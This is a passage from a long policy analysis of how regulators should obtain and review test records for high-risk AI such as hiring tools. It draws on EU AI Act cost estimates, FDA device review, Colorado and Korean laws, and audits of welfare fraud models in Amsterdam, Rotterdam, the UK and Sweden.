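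Companies are therefore right that files can leak from a regulator, but neither agency stopped collecting them. The EU approved the vaccine later that December, after its regulator had read the evidence needed to assess the vaccine's safety. The two cases support protecting files better and making fewer copies of them.

Article 78 requires authorities to take "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures, without specifying any technical ones, and to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. An authority that keeps data sets for years after closing a case would clearly breach the deletion duty, but it is less clear how long an authority may keep a file to compare with the tool's next version.

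Remote access would reduce the number of copies. The investigators could examine the 1,000 test applications on the company's system and take away only the counts for each group. Margoni and King suggest secure processing environments, which EU law already uses for other sensitive data. Gauci wants regulators to have special facilities for reviewing algorithms.

When investigators view records on a system the company controls, the company could change a record between visits, or watch which files they open and work out what they suspect. The authority could detect changes without storing the data by recording a cryptographic hash of each file on the first visit. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and even a small edit produces a different code. To hide its line of inquiry, the authority would need a copy of the files or a system run by someone else.

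### What the file costs

Arguments about cost often combine the costs of testing a system, writing the documentation and giving it to regulators. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats the oldest official figures, which come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the original AI Act. If harmonised standards were available, all providers of high-risk systems together would pay at most €100 million to €500 million a year to comply, plus about €100 million for verification. Documentation, traceability and the provision of information would cost about €8,000 per system.

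Industry figures are much higher. DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) cites €319,000, which it attributes to the same impact assessment, and €600,000 with certification and staff included. It bases the second figure on work by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel about AI standards, and equates it with a loss of 30–40% of a smaller company's profits. The €319,000 figure is about forty times €8,000, so it must cover far more than documentation. The €600,000 includes certification by an outside body, which a hiring tool doesn't need.

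#### The savings claimed for the amendment

Shorter files account for very little of the €297 million to €433 million a year that the Commission expected its November 2025 proposal to save:

| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler documentation for small mid-caps | 25% of €8,000, for 1,250 companies | €2.5 million |
| Later start for the high-risk rules | 34% of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million |
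| No duty on companies to ensure AI literacy | €1,000 each for 222,750 companies | €222.75 million |
| No registration of exempt systems | 2.5 hours at €40, for 1,485 companies | €148,500 |
| More supervision by the AI Office | 62 fewer officials | €3.7 million |

The Commission's estimate of the saving on documentation also appears to contain a mistake. The Commission started with 38,000 small mid-caps and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that the Act's requirements affect 10% of those developers. This gives about 520 companies. The Commission's figure was 1,250, which is roughly the result without the 41%. With 520 companies, the saving falls to about €1 million.

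The estimate for the later start has a different weakness. The 34% is the average extra cost that companies expected from complying without harmonised standards, in a survey of signatories to the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for early compliance. About 40% of respondents gave no figure. The average is 34% only if they are counted as expecting no increase, and about 57% if they are left out. However, respondents may have overstated the increase, because they were predicting their own costs and knew that the Commission was considering relief.

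The estimated total savings no longer hold because the final law, unlike the proposal, still requires companies to take measures to support AI literacy and providers to register exempt systems. The literacy change alone accounted for at least half of the claimed savings. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) called the estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and warned that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

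#### Writing the file and handing it over

The more convincing complaints are about the work of writing the documentation. The *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) from ACT, an app developers' association, supported simpler documentation for small mid-caps because many have resources as limited as smaller firms'. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) complained that makers of industrial robots or medical devices with AI must go through two conformity assessments, each with its own documentation.

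That complaint overstates the problem. For a medical device, the AI requirements form part of the device's existing assessment, and Article 11 of the Act calls for a single set of technical documentation, though the manufacturer still has to write more than before. For the robot, the 2026 amendment went further and removed machinery from the products to which the AI requirements apply directly.

None of these estimates covers the cost of sending a finished file to a regulator. The nearest is the €100 for entering a system in the EU database, but a register entry is much shorter than a set of test logs. If answering a reasoned request took two employees a week, it would cost €3,200 at the Commission's rate of €40 an hour. If nine bodies each made a request, the total would be €28,800, a serious sum for a start-up. If one authority collected the file and shared it with the others, the company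 would pay only the €3,200.

Cost is a good reason to coordinate requests, but not to send regulators less, because a partial file can cost more to hand over than a complete one. Selecting and redacting documents takes time, and a dispute over what is "strictly necessary" may require lawyers. The AI Office can also reclaim the full cost of its supervision when a company doesn't comply, so a company in breach that made its records hard to obtain could end up paying for the extra work.

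### Whether companies would test less

Suppose the hiring company's engineers wonder whether their tool marks down people who have been ill. If they run a test and find a gap, the report could later prove that the company knew, so a cautious lawyer might advise them not to run it.

The University of Pennsylvania made a similar argument to the US Supreme Court. After the university refused Rosalie Tung tenure, she alleged discrimination, and the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law demanded the confidential reviews of her work and that of five male colleagues. The university argued that reviewers would be less honest if the agency could read their letters. In 1990, the Court unanimously ordered disclosure. It considered the harm speculative and suggested that some reviewers might instead support their opinions with more specific examples.

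The case is unusually close to the dispute over Article 77, because an equality regulator wanted records that could prove discrimination and couldn't easily get the evidence elsewhere. But the judges had no data to support their reasoning about how people would behave. A company, unlike a reviewer, can also decide not to create the evidence.

Aviation offers better support for the candour argument. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish staff for them. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA has received well over a million reports, so people do volunteer information when they have this protection, but the number of reports doesn't show how many people would have stayed silent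 without it.

However, pilots volunteer information that the FAA might never have discovered, while the AI Act requires companies to produce technical documentation. An aircraft manufacturer can't use NASA's reporting system to hide a failed safety test, because it must show the FAA that a new design meets the requirements. The hiring company's file is much more like the manufacturer's evidence than a pilot's report.

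The Act also limits how far a company can protect itself by testing less. The company must test before sale and keep signed logs, or risk a fine. Indirect discrimination under EU law doesn't require intent, so ignorance is no excuse. The incentive to avoid testing is strongest where the duty to test is vague, as with the choice of groups to test. If standards or guidance required separate results for disabled applicants, failure to run that test would be evidence against the company.

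For tests beyond the legal minimum, a regulator could keep access to the records but limit the penalty. In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency offered much lower penalties to companies that found violations through their own audits, reported them promptly and corrected them. It opposed laws in some states that kept courts and regulators from using such audits by making them privileged.

When setting a fine under the AI Act, authorities must already consider how far the company cooperated and whether it reported the infringement itself. The AI Office also faces limits on how it uses what it learns. According to the amendment's preamble, for example, it needs the company's consent to use information from an investigation under the EU's online platform law to enforce the AI Act. A published policy on fines would give engineers a clearer reason to run extra tests, because the company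 could estimate in advance what an honest report would cost.

### Secrecy from the public or from the regulator

Trade secrecy and security are good reasons not to publish the full file, since code, parameters, privately collected data and exploitable weaknesses should be kept from competitors and attackers. But they justify only setting conditions on a regulator's access, such as requiring it to be remote, requiring prompt deletion and excluding material unrelated to the system's risks. The trade agreements add some protection for source code, but none for the test results.

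The burden of handing over a file is a reason for authorities to request it once, in a standard format, and then share it, not a reason to keep it secret from anyone.

Only the candour argument is directly about keeping evidence from the regulator, since a company that fears a fine gains little from hiding the evidence only from the public. The argument applies mainly to tests that the law doesn't require, and lower fines for companies that report their own failures would address most of that concern. If regulators couldn't see the records of compulsory tests either, they would have to take the company's word that its tool had passed.

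## The case for filing the records before sale

An authority may ask for the hiring tool's test records without suspecting anything, but it has little reason to pick that tool until somebody complains. Suppose employers use the tool to rank 20,000 well-qualified applicants a month, and the authority first opens the file after ten months. By then the tool has ranked 200,000 applicants, including 8,000 who have had a long illness if the rate is 4%, as in the company's test data. At the error rates in the same data, which the company had before it first sold the tool, about 2,100 more of those 8,000 have been ranked in the bottom half than if the tool had treated them like everyone else.

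Supporters of filing or review before sale want a regulator to have those figures by then too. Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, made an early case for this in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), which proposed a federal agency that could keep some complex algorithms off the market until their developers had shown they were safe and effective. His main reason was that learning algorithms are hard to predict and explain, so courts struggle to work out afterwards who was at fault.

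The law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale apply the idea to high-risk AI in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024). They would treat such a system as unlawful until its developer had justified it, for example by showing that it is accurate and doesn't discriminate. The company, which has the evidence, would then bear the burden of proof, rather than a rejected applicant who may not know that software ranked the applications.

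One advantage of waiting for complaints is that regulators learn from them where to look. The investigators of the hiring tool examined the 40 people with a long illness separately because the complaints were about illness. An official reading the same file before sale might have checked only sex and age and found no problem. The success of early review therefore depends heavily on which groups the company has to report on.

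The EU already requires outside review of some biometric systems and approval of trials on real people, but most hiring tools reach the market without either. American medicine is the best example of a system that applies review to a whole industry.

### How the FDA reviews a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (August 2026), it had authorised 1,357 devices with AI. The table shows how many AI devices took each of the three routes to market up to July 2023, as counted by Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

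| Route | For which devices | What the company must show | AI devices | FDA's target | Standard fee, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | That the new device is substantially equivalent to the old one | 668 | 90 days | $26,067 |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | That the device is safe and effective for its purpose | 20 | 150 days | $173,782 |
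| Premarket approval | High risk | The same, usually with clinical trials | 3 | 180 days | $579,272 |

The targets leave out the time that the FDA spends waiting for a company's answers.

A company can't sell software that flags possible strokes on brain scans until the FDA clears it. If a similar product is on sale, the company names it as the "predicate" and submits a comparison of the two, along with its own test results. FDA staff check that the submission is complete and then review it. If the tests included too few scans of older women, for example, staff can pause the review and ask for more, and the company has up to 180 days to reply.

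FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025, sets out what a submission for an AI device should contain:

- a description of the software, its users and what they will see;
- an assessment of the risks, including the risk that users misunderstand the output;
- the sources of the training and test data, and how well they represent the patients;
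- test results, with separate figures for relevant groups such as women or older people;
- a plan for monitoring the device after sale, where the company needs one;
- a summary for the public, which can include a "model card", a short standard sheet on what the model does and how well.

Most of this would also appear in the technical documentation of a European hiring tool, but an official reads the American version before anyone relies on the product.

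The guidance was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the FDA had made finishing it a top priority for the next twelve months. Even a final version wouldn't bind companies, though a company that ignores it can expect more questions. The FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, and in August it issued a discussion paper asking how it should evaluate devices that use it before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

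Early review can let a regulator require more testing for a neglected group without waiting for patients to be misdiagnosed and complain. In January 2024, the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps doctors decide whether a skin lesion might be cancer. The studies included few melanomas from some groups because the disease is rarer among them. The FDA let the company sell the device but required it to run further tests on patients representative of the US population, including those groups. However, the device went on sale while its accuracy for those groups was still uncertain.

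### Changes approved in advance

Critics of premarket review often object that software changes too quickly for it. A company that retrains its stroke software every three months can't wait another three for each clearance, and if it skips the updates, patients get a worse product.

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, on which it issued final guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The company submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. For the stroke software, the plan might have these parts:

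1. A description of the changes. The company will retrain the model on scans from new hospitals and new makes of scanner.
2. A protocol for making and testing them. Each new version must find at least 90% of strokes in a set of scans that the engineers have never used for training, both overall and among women and patients over 75.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

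The company can then release any version that passes, without making a new submission. The plan doesn't cover a version that finds only 86% of strokes in women, or a change of purpose, such as looking for tumours.

This also fixes the pass mark before the test. Otherwise, a regulator of hiring tools would have to reconstruct the mark from the file's version history. The AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider planned in its original file, but nobody outside the company approves the plan for a hiring tool.

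Few companies used the option at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted such plans in 28 (16.7%) of the 168 device authorisations it covered from 2024. The plans are harder to write for a product built on another firm's general-purpose model, because the device maker may not know what the next update will change. A plan can still require the device maker to run the full set of tests before switching to the new model.

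### What outsiders can see

The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence behind its decisions, and researchers have used them to judge how carefully companies test for differences between patients. Among 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023, Lin and colleagues found that 95.5% of summaries didn't describe the study population's demographics, and 91.3% reported no assessment of bias. Only 60 gave separate results for any patient group. Of these, 49 covered sex, 37 age, 17 race or ethnicity, and one skin tone.

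Reporting has improved since then. Lin and colleagues found a bias assessment in 2.5% of summaries from before 2021 and in 19.3% of later ones. Of the 168 summaries from 2024, 43.5% gave the sex of the people studied and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. But these details describe only who took part. A company can state that half its patients were women without reporting how well the device worked for them. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined clinical studies of 903 devices and found sex-specific data in less than a third and results for age groups in a quarter.

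If a summary doesn't report a test, the company may never have run it, or the FDA may have read the results without publishing them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that summaries may omit material that companies sent to the FDA, though they expect the summaries to include most safety and effectiveness data. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* also notes that the summaries may lack information that some readers need. These studies therefore measure public reporting well, but they are a rather poor guide to the quality of the FDA's review.

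Pre-sale filings also matter for the dispute over rights bodies' access. In this model, one regulator has the full submission and everyone else gets a summary. If the EU copied it without changing anything else, an equality body would still have to ask the market surveillance authority for the test logs, but it would probably get them sooner because the authority would already have them.

### Recalls of devices that passed review

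Recalls offer a rough check on whether the FDA's review catches faults. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research had reported for all 510(k) devices. Many of the faults were therefore probably present when the FDA cleared the devices.

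Lee and colleagues also compared devices by how the company had tested them. The 510(k) route doesn't require companies to test devices on patients before clearance, and some companies reported no clinical validation. Their devices had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The researchers suggest requiring such tests, or granting clearances that lapse unless the company produces confirming data.

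A later study makes this link look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which companies recalled 43:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw recall rate is three times as high for devices without a clinical study, but most of the difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimate a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one. The 95% intervals, 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%, are much wider than the gap between the estimates.

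Hardware may explain part of the change. Companies recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with equipment but only 2.1% of standalone software, and a scanner can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Ren and colleagues adjusted for this, while Lee and colleagues didn't.

Neither study can show whether premarket review works, because every device studied had been through it. They compare products that the FDA cleared on stronger and weaker evidence, so they are relevant to what evidence a regulator should ask for. Recalls are also a poor measure of discrimination, because a device that is consistently less accurate for Black patients may be working as it did when the FDA cleared it, and its maker may never recall it.

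### Laws that leave the records with the company

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required AI developers to tell the state's attorney general about known discrimination risks within 90 days of discovering them, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A company whose test revealed the gap for people with a long illness would have had to report it without being asked. The duty had a weakness, since a company that never ran the test would have had nothing to report.

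Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, after complaints from industry and the federal government (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). It is due to apply from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it.

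Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law requires developers to keep records demonstrating their compliance for three years after creating them, regardless of the date of the last sale. A company could therefore delete a document from January 2027 in January 2030 while employers were still using the tool it describes. The AI Act's ten-year rule offers much better protection to someone who discovers the harm late.

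South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also leaves the documentation with the company but makes part of it public. A company must check in advance whether its system is "high-impact", the Korean counterpart of high-risk, and can ask the science minister to decide, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. A company with a high-impact system needs plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users, and must keep the supporting documents for five years. According to another law firm, Baker Botts, it must also publish the main contents of those plans on its website, though it may leave out trade secrets.

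A Korean applicant can therefore read how a company says it manages risk, which an applicant in the EU usually can't. But the plans needn't include the test logs, and companies face little pressure to make them accurate. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, according to Kabar's *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law*. The US government's International Trade Administration says the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except where a system causes serious harm such as a death or a human rights violation. During that period, officials will usually look at the records only after someone has been harmed.

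*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, criticises the Korean duties as too focused on process. It proposes replacing the self-assessments and documentation with measurable targets for each sector, and having a public institute test systems already in use. Such tests could catch faults that no document reveals. But they would come after the system had begun to affect people, and a regulator would find it hard to set a sensible target for hiring tools without seeing how existing ones perform.

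#### The FTC's demands

Where no law requires a file, a regulator may have to rely on general powers. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the investigation, who said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also covered safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

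These powers are broad. The FTC can use them without an AI law, and it can question people as well as collect documents. But it used them after the incidents, and it can collect only the records the companies happened to make and keep. If a company had never tested how its product treats disabled people, even a 50-page demand would produce no test results. The FTC also had to work out what to ask for, whereas a European regulator can start from the list in Annex IV.

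### Delay, cost and empty approval

Businesses worry most about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could hold up useful tools for patients and discourage investment. It also said the framework could err in either direction, so it wasn't opposing all review. The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice on its discussion paper, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*.

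The objection about delay is strong in medicine, because patients may die while a good stroke detector waits for clearance. It is weaker for a hiring tool, since employers can go on reading CVs themselves. Delay still does harm if the tool discriminates less than the recruiters it assists, but the company would need test results to prove that, and it would have to file those same results.

Review also costs money. A start-up could probably afford the FDA's 510(k) fee, and small businesses pay only a quarter of it. It could rarely afford the fee for premarket approval, let alone the clinical trials. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves to have its own rules, separate from those for commercial devices. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* backed the plan. The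 same reasoning could justify a lighter procedure for a university that ranks applicants with its own software than for a company that sells ranking software to hundreds of employers.

The more damaging objection is that approval may involve little scrutiny. Nearly 97% of the devices that Lin and colleagues studied came through the 510(k) route. The FDA may have cleared a device's predicate the same way, so a gap in the evidence for one device can carry over to later ones. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reported that, of the 1,357 AI devices in the August 2026 paper, researchers found only three whose makers had tested whether they improved patients' health. A hiring regulator that cleared each new tool because it resembled an earlier one would repeat any mistakes it had made in clearing the earlier tool.

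A regulator's approval can protect a company in court. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval shields a device's maker from many claims under state law. The Court had allowed such claims over a 510(k) device in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), partly because the 510(k) process focuses on whether a device is equivalent to an existing one, not on whether it is safe. Any licensing law for hiring tools would need to say that a licence is no defence to a discrimination claim.

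### Filing without approval

Companies could instead file their records before sale without waiting for approval. The provider of the hiring tool would upload its signed test logs, results for each group and reasons for accepting the remaining risk when it registers the tool, and could start selling the same day. The closest existing AI rule is in South Korea. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), operators of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations may have to report to the ministry how they have carried out their risk management plans. Only very large models reach that threshold, so the rule does not cover an ordinary hiring tool.

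Filing would avoid the queue, and most of the added cost, because the AI Act already requires the company to write the file. It would also solve several problems that arise when the company is the only one with a copy:

- The company couldn't move a pass mark or drop a failed test after a complaint.
- The records would survive if the company went bankrupt.
- An authority could compare the files of twenty hiring tools and investigate the one with the strangest results, without waiting for an applicant to suspect something.

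Filing the records before sale has drawbacks, but they are manageable. A central store of files would attract hackers, so source code, model parameters and raw job applications should stay with the company. Leaving out the code would also avoid most of the conflict with trade agreements. A company might later claim that the authority had accepted its file by not objecting, so the law should state that a lack of objection doesn't count as approval.

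An even lighter version would have the company file only a cryptographic hash of its records, so that the authority could detect any later changes to them. But a hash wouldn't help anyone find a harmful tool early, which is the main reason for filing.

Experience with American food law suggests that companies may not file. A firm that wants to sell a dietary supplement with a new ingredient must generally send the FDA its safety evidence 75 days before sale, though the FDA doesn't approve the product. In 2022, the FDA proposed temporary leniency for firms that had missed this step, which suggests that noncompliance was common. The EU could make the duty harder to ignore by blocking registration of a high-risk system in its database until the provider uploads the file. A provider that wrongly declared its system exempt would still avoid this check.

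## Whether test records reveal harm to vulnerable groups

Filing the records before sale helps only if they show whom a tool harms. Take a hiring tool that its provider has tested on 10,000 qualified applicants, 1,000 of them disabled. The tool wrongly rejects 5% of the applicants without a disability and 20% of those with one:

| Group | Qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
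| Not disabled | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
| Disabled | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 650 | 6.5% |

A tool that wrongly rejected 6.5% of people overall would pass a test with an overall limit of 7%, even if it wrongly rejected one group more often than the other. A tool that wrongly rejected 6.5% of each group would get the same overall result. A regulator could tell the two tools apart only by the figures for each group. Annex IV requires these figures for the groups the provider intends the tool to be used on.

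Regulators need group sizes to judge how certain those figures are. If the test had included only 50 disabled people and the tool had wrongly rejected 10, the rate would still be 20%, but it would be much less certain. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50), or about 5.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) runs from roughly 9% to 31%. The error rate for disabled applicants might be anywhere from less than twice to more than six times the rate for other applicants. With 1,000 disabled people in the test, the interval would narrow to between 17.5% and 22.5%.

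To estimate how often a hiring tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants to within 5 percentage points, a company would need to test it on about 250 of them. If one applicant in ten is disabled, the company would have to test 2,500 people or recruit more disabled applicants. A very small sample can make a harmful tool look safe. A tool that wrongly rejects 20% of disabled applicants has about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) of wrongly rejecting none of the first five, and its provider could truthfully report an error rate of zero for that group.

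### Four welfare systems

Companies rarely publish the full test records of hiring tools. Welfare agencies have had to disclose more because freedom of information laws apply to them. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained records or data on three of the four systems below, and the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, obtained an analysis of the fourth.

| System | Who examined the records | When | What happened to the system |
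|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The city's own analysts, later journalists | Before the live pilot and after it | The city stopped it in 2023 |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | The city's court of audit, later journalists | After about four years of use | The city paused it in 2021 |
| The UK's model for benefit advances | The government department, then the charity | During use | The department kept it and promised to retrain it |
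| Sweden's model for parental benefit | A state inspectorate, later journalists | During use | The agency disputed the findings and kept it for years |

#### Amsterdam

Smart Check selected which welfare applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

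Before deployment, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later calculated four fairness measures for this first version. A wrong flag here is one on an application that didn't need investigating.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
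|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among people who didn't need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth. The city used the second measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations.

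Multiplying the share of applicants flagged by the share of flags that were wrong gives the share of applicants wrongly flagged. For Dutch applicants, this is 34.58% × 39.60% = 13.70%. If a model flags one group more often than another, the city therefore cannot equalise both the share of applicants wrongly flagged and the share of flags that were wrong.

To reduce the bias, the city changed the weight of past cases in training. Among people whose applications had needed investigating, for example, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. On a retest, the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city didn't notice because it hadn't tested for parenthood.

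In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first result. It also sent more people to investigators than intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, stopped the pilot that November. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

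Chance may explain part of the reversal. If half the applicants had been women, and the model had wrongly flagged 12.2% of them and 10% of the men, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −0.9 to +5.3 points, which includes zero. The city could still reasonably stop, since it couldn't show that the model was fair and had little benefit to weigh against the risk.

The city made that decision based on its own figures, before Lighthouse Reports finished its audit. Outside scrutiny still seems to have mattered. Groot Wassink told the council he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

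#### Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

In 2021, Rotterdam's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). The auditors couldn't trace which ethical choices the city had made, and warned that low literacy might act as a proxy for other traits and bias the results. The city accepted all six recommendations and, according to a story published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, paused the model that year after the auditors' findings. Gaps in the documentation were therefore enough to prompt concern, though thousands of investigations had already taken place.

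Lighthouse Reports took nearly two years to get the model, its code and its training data, and got the data only because the city had accidentally left it inside another file. In the code, the journalists found a script that tested whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed it hadn't used the script, though it said similar internal checks had later found bias it couldn't remove. A regulator who read only the code might have concluded that the city had used the script, while signed test logs would have shown whether it did.

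The journalists then ran the model themselves. They made two copies of the data, identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They did the same for other traits and for combinations of them:

- Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be rated high-risk.
- People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch.
- Migrant mothers were more than five times as likely as single Dutch men.

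Some of these invented people had unlikely combinations of traits, so the ratios describe the model's behavior better than its effect on actual residents of Rotterdam. The training data also contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, even though age influenced the scores more than any other input. A regulator could have found this serious flaw from a simple table of group sizes.

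#### The UK's benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Advances let people with a new claim get money early. Staff review the requests the model rates as high-risk and can refuse them.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) mentioned a fairness analysis of its fraud detection model in an annual report but didn't publish it, stating only that the results raised no "immediate concerns", according to Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. Public Law Project obtained an analysis from February 2024 through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that it showed statistically significant disparities for every characteristic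 examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. Such disparities aren't necessarily discrimination, so DWP's reassurance may have been sincere, but outsiders couldn't judge it without the figures.

Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* describes how DWP committed to publishing such analyses after a parliamentary committee criticised it. DWP did so in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. In the results selected here, 1 means no difference between the groups, and a flag counts as correct if staff then refused the advance.

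| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of a flag | Relative likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People who reported an illness | People who didn't | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People over 65 can rarely claim this benefit and made up only 0.1% of the data, so the figure of 49 is less dramatic than it looks. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are more worrying. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as the comparison group, and its flags were correct much less often.

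DWP judged that the results for some age groups and for non-UK nationals warranted further action. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but its flags were no more likely to be correct for them. The gap is large by Amsterdam's measure, because a model that flags one group 2.27 times as often as another, with equal accuracy, also wrongly flags 2.27 times as large a share of that group.

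The department concluded that it could reasonably keep the model and would retrain it. It had some good arguments. Staff don't know that the model has flagged a request, which should reduce their bias, and the flagged requests they approve are delayed by a median of one day. The model is also 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random check. But it scores around a million people a year, and DWP told Parliament that the model had directly saved a modest sum, less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refusals.

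Despite publication, the department isn't consistently open. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, complains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department redacted heavily and fought in court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. DWP also withholds the model's name and version from *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a separate public record with the same title as the assessment, so outsiders can't check which version a fairness result belongs to.

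In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and stated that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model, which selects existing claims for review.

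#### Sweden

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which parents to check for fraud when they claimed benefit for staying at home with a sick child. A state inspectorate studied the model in 2018 and concluded that it didn't treat people equally. The agency rejected the analysis and kept using the model.

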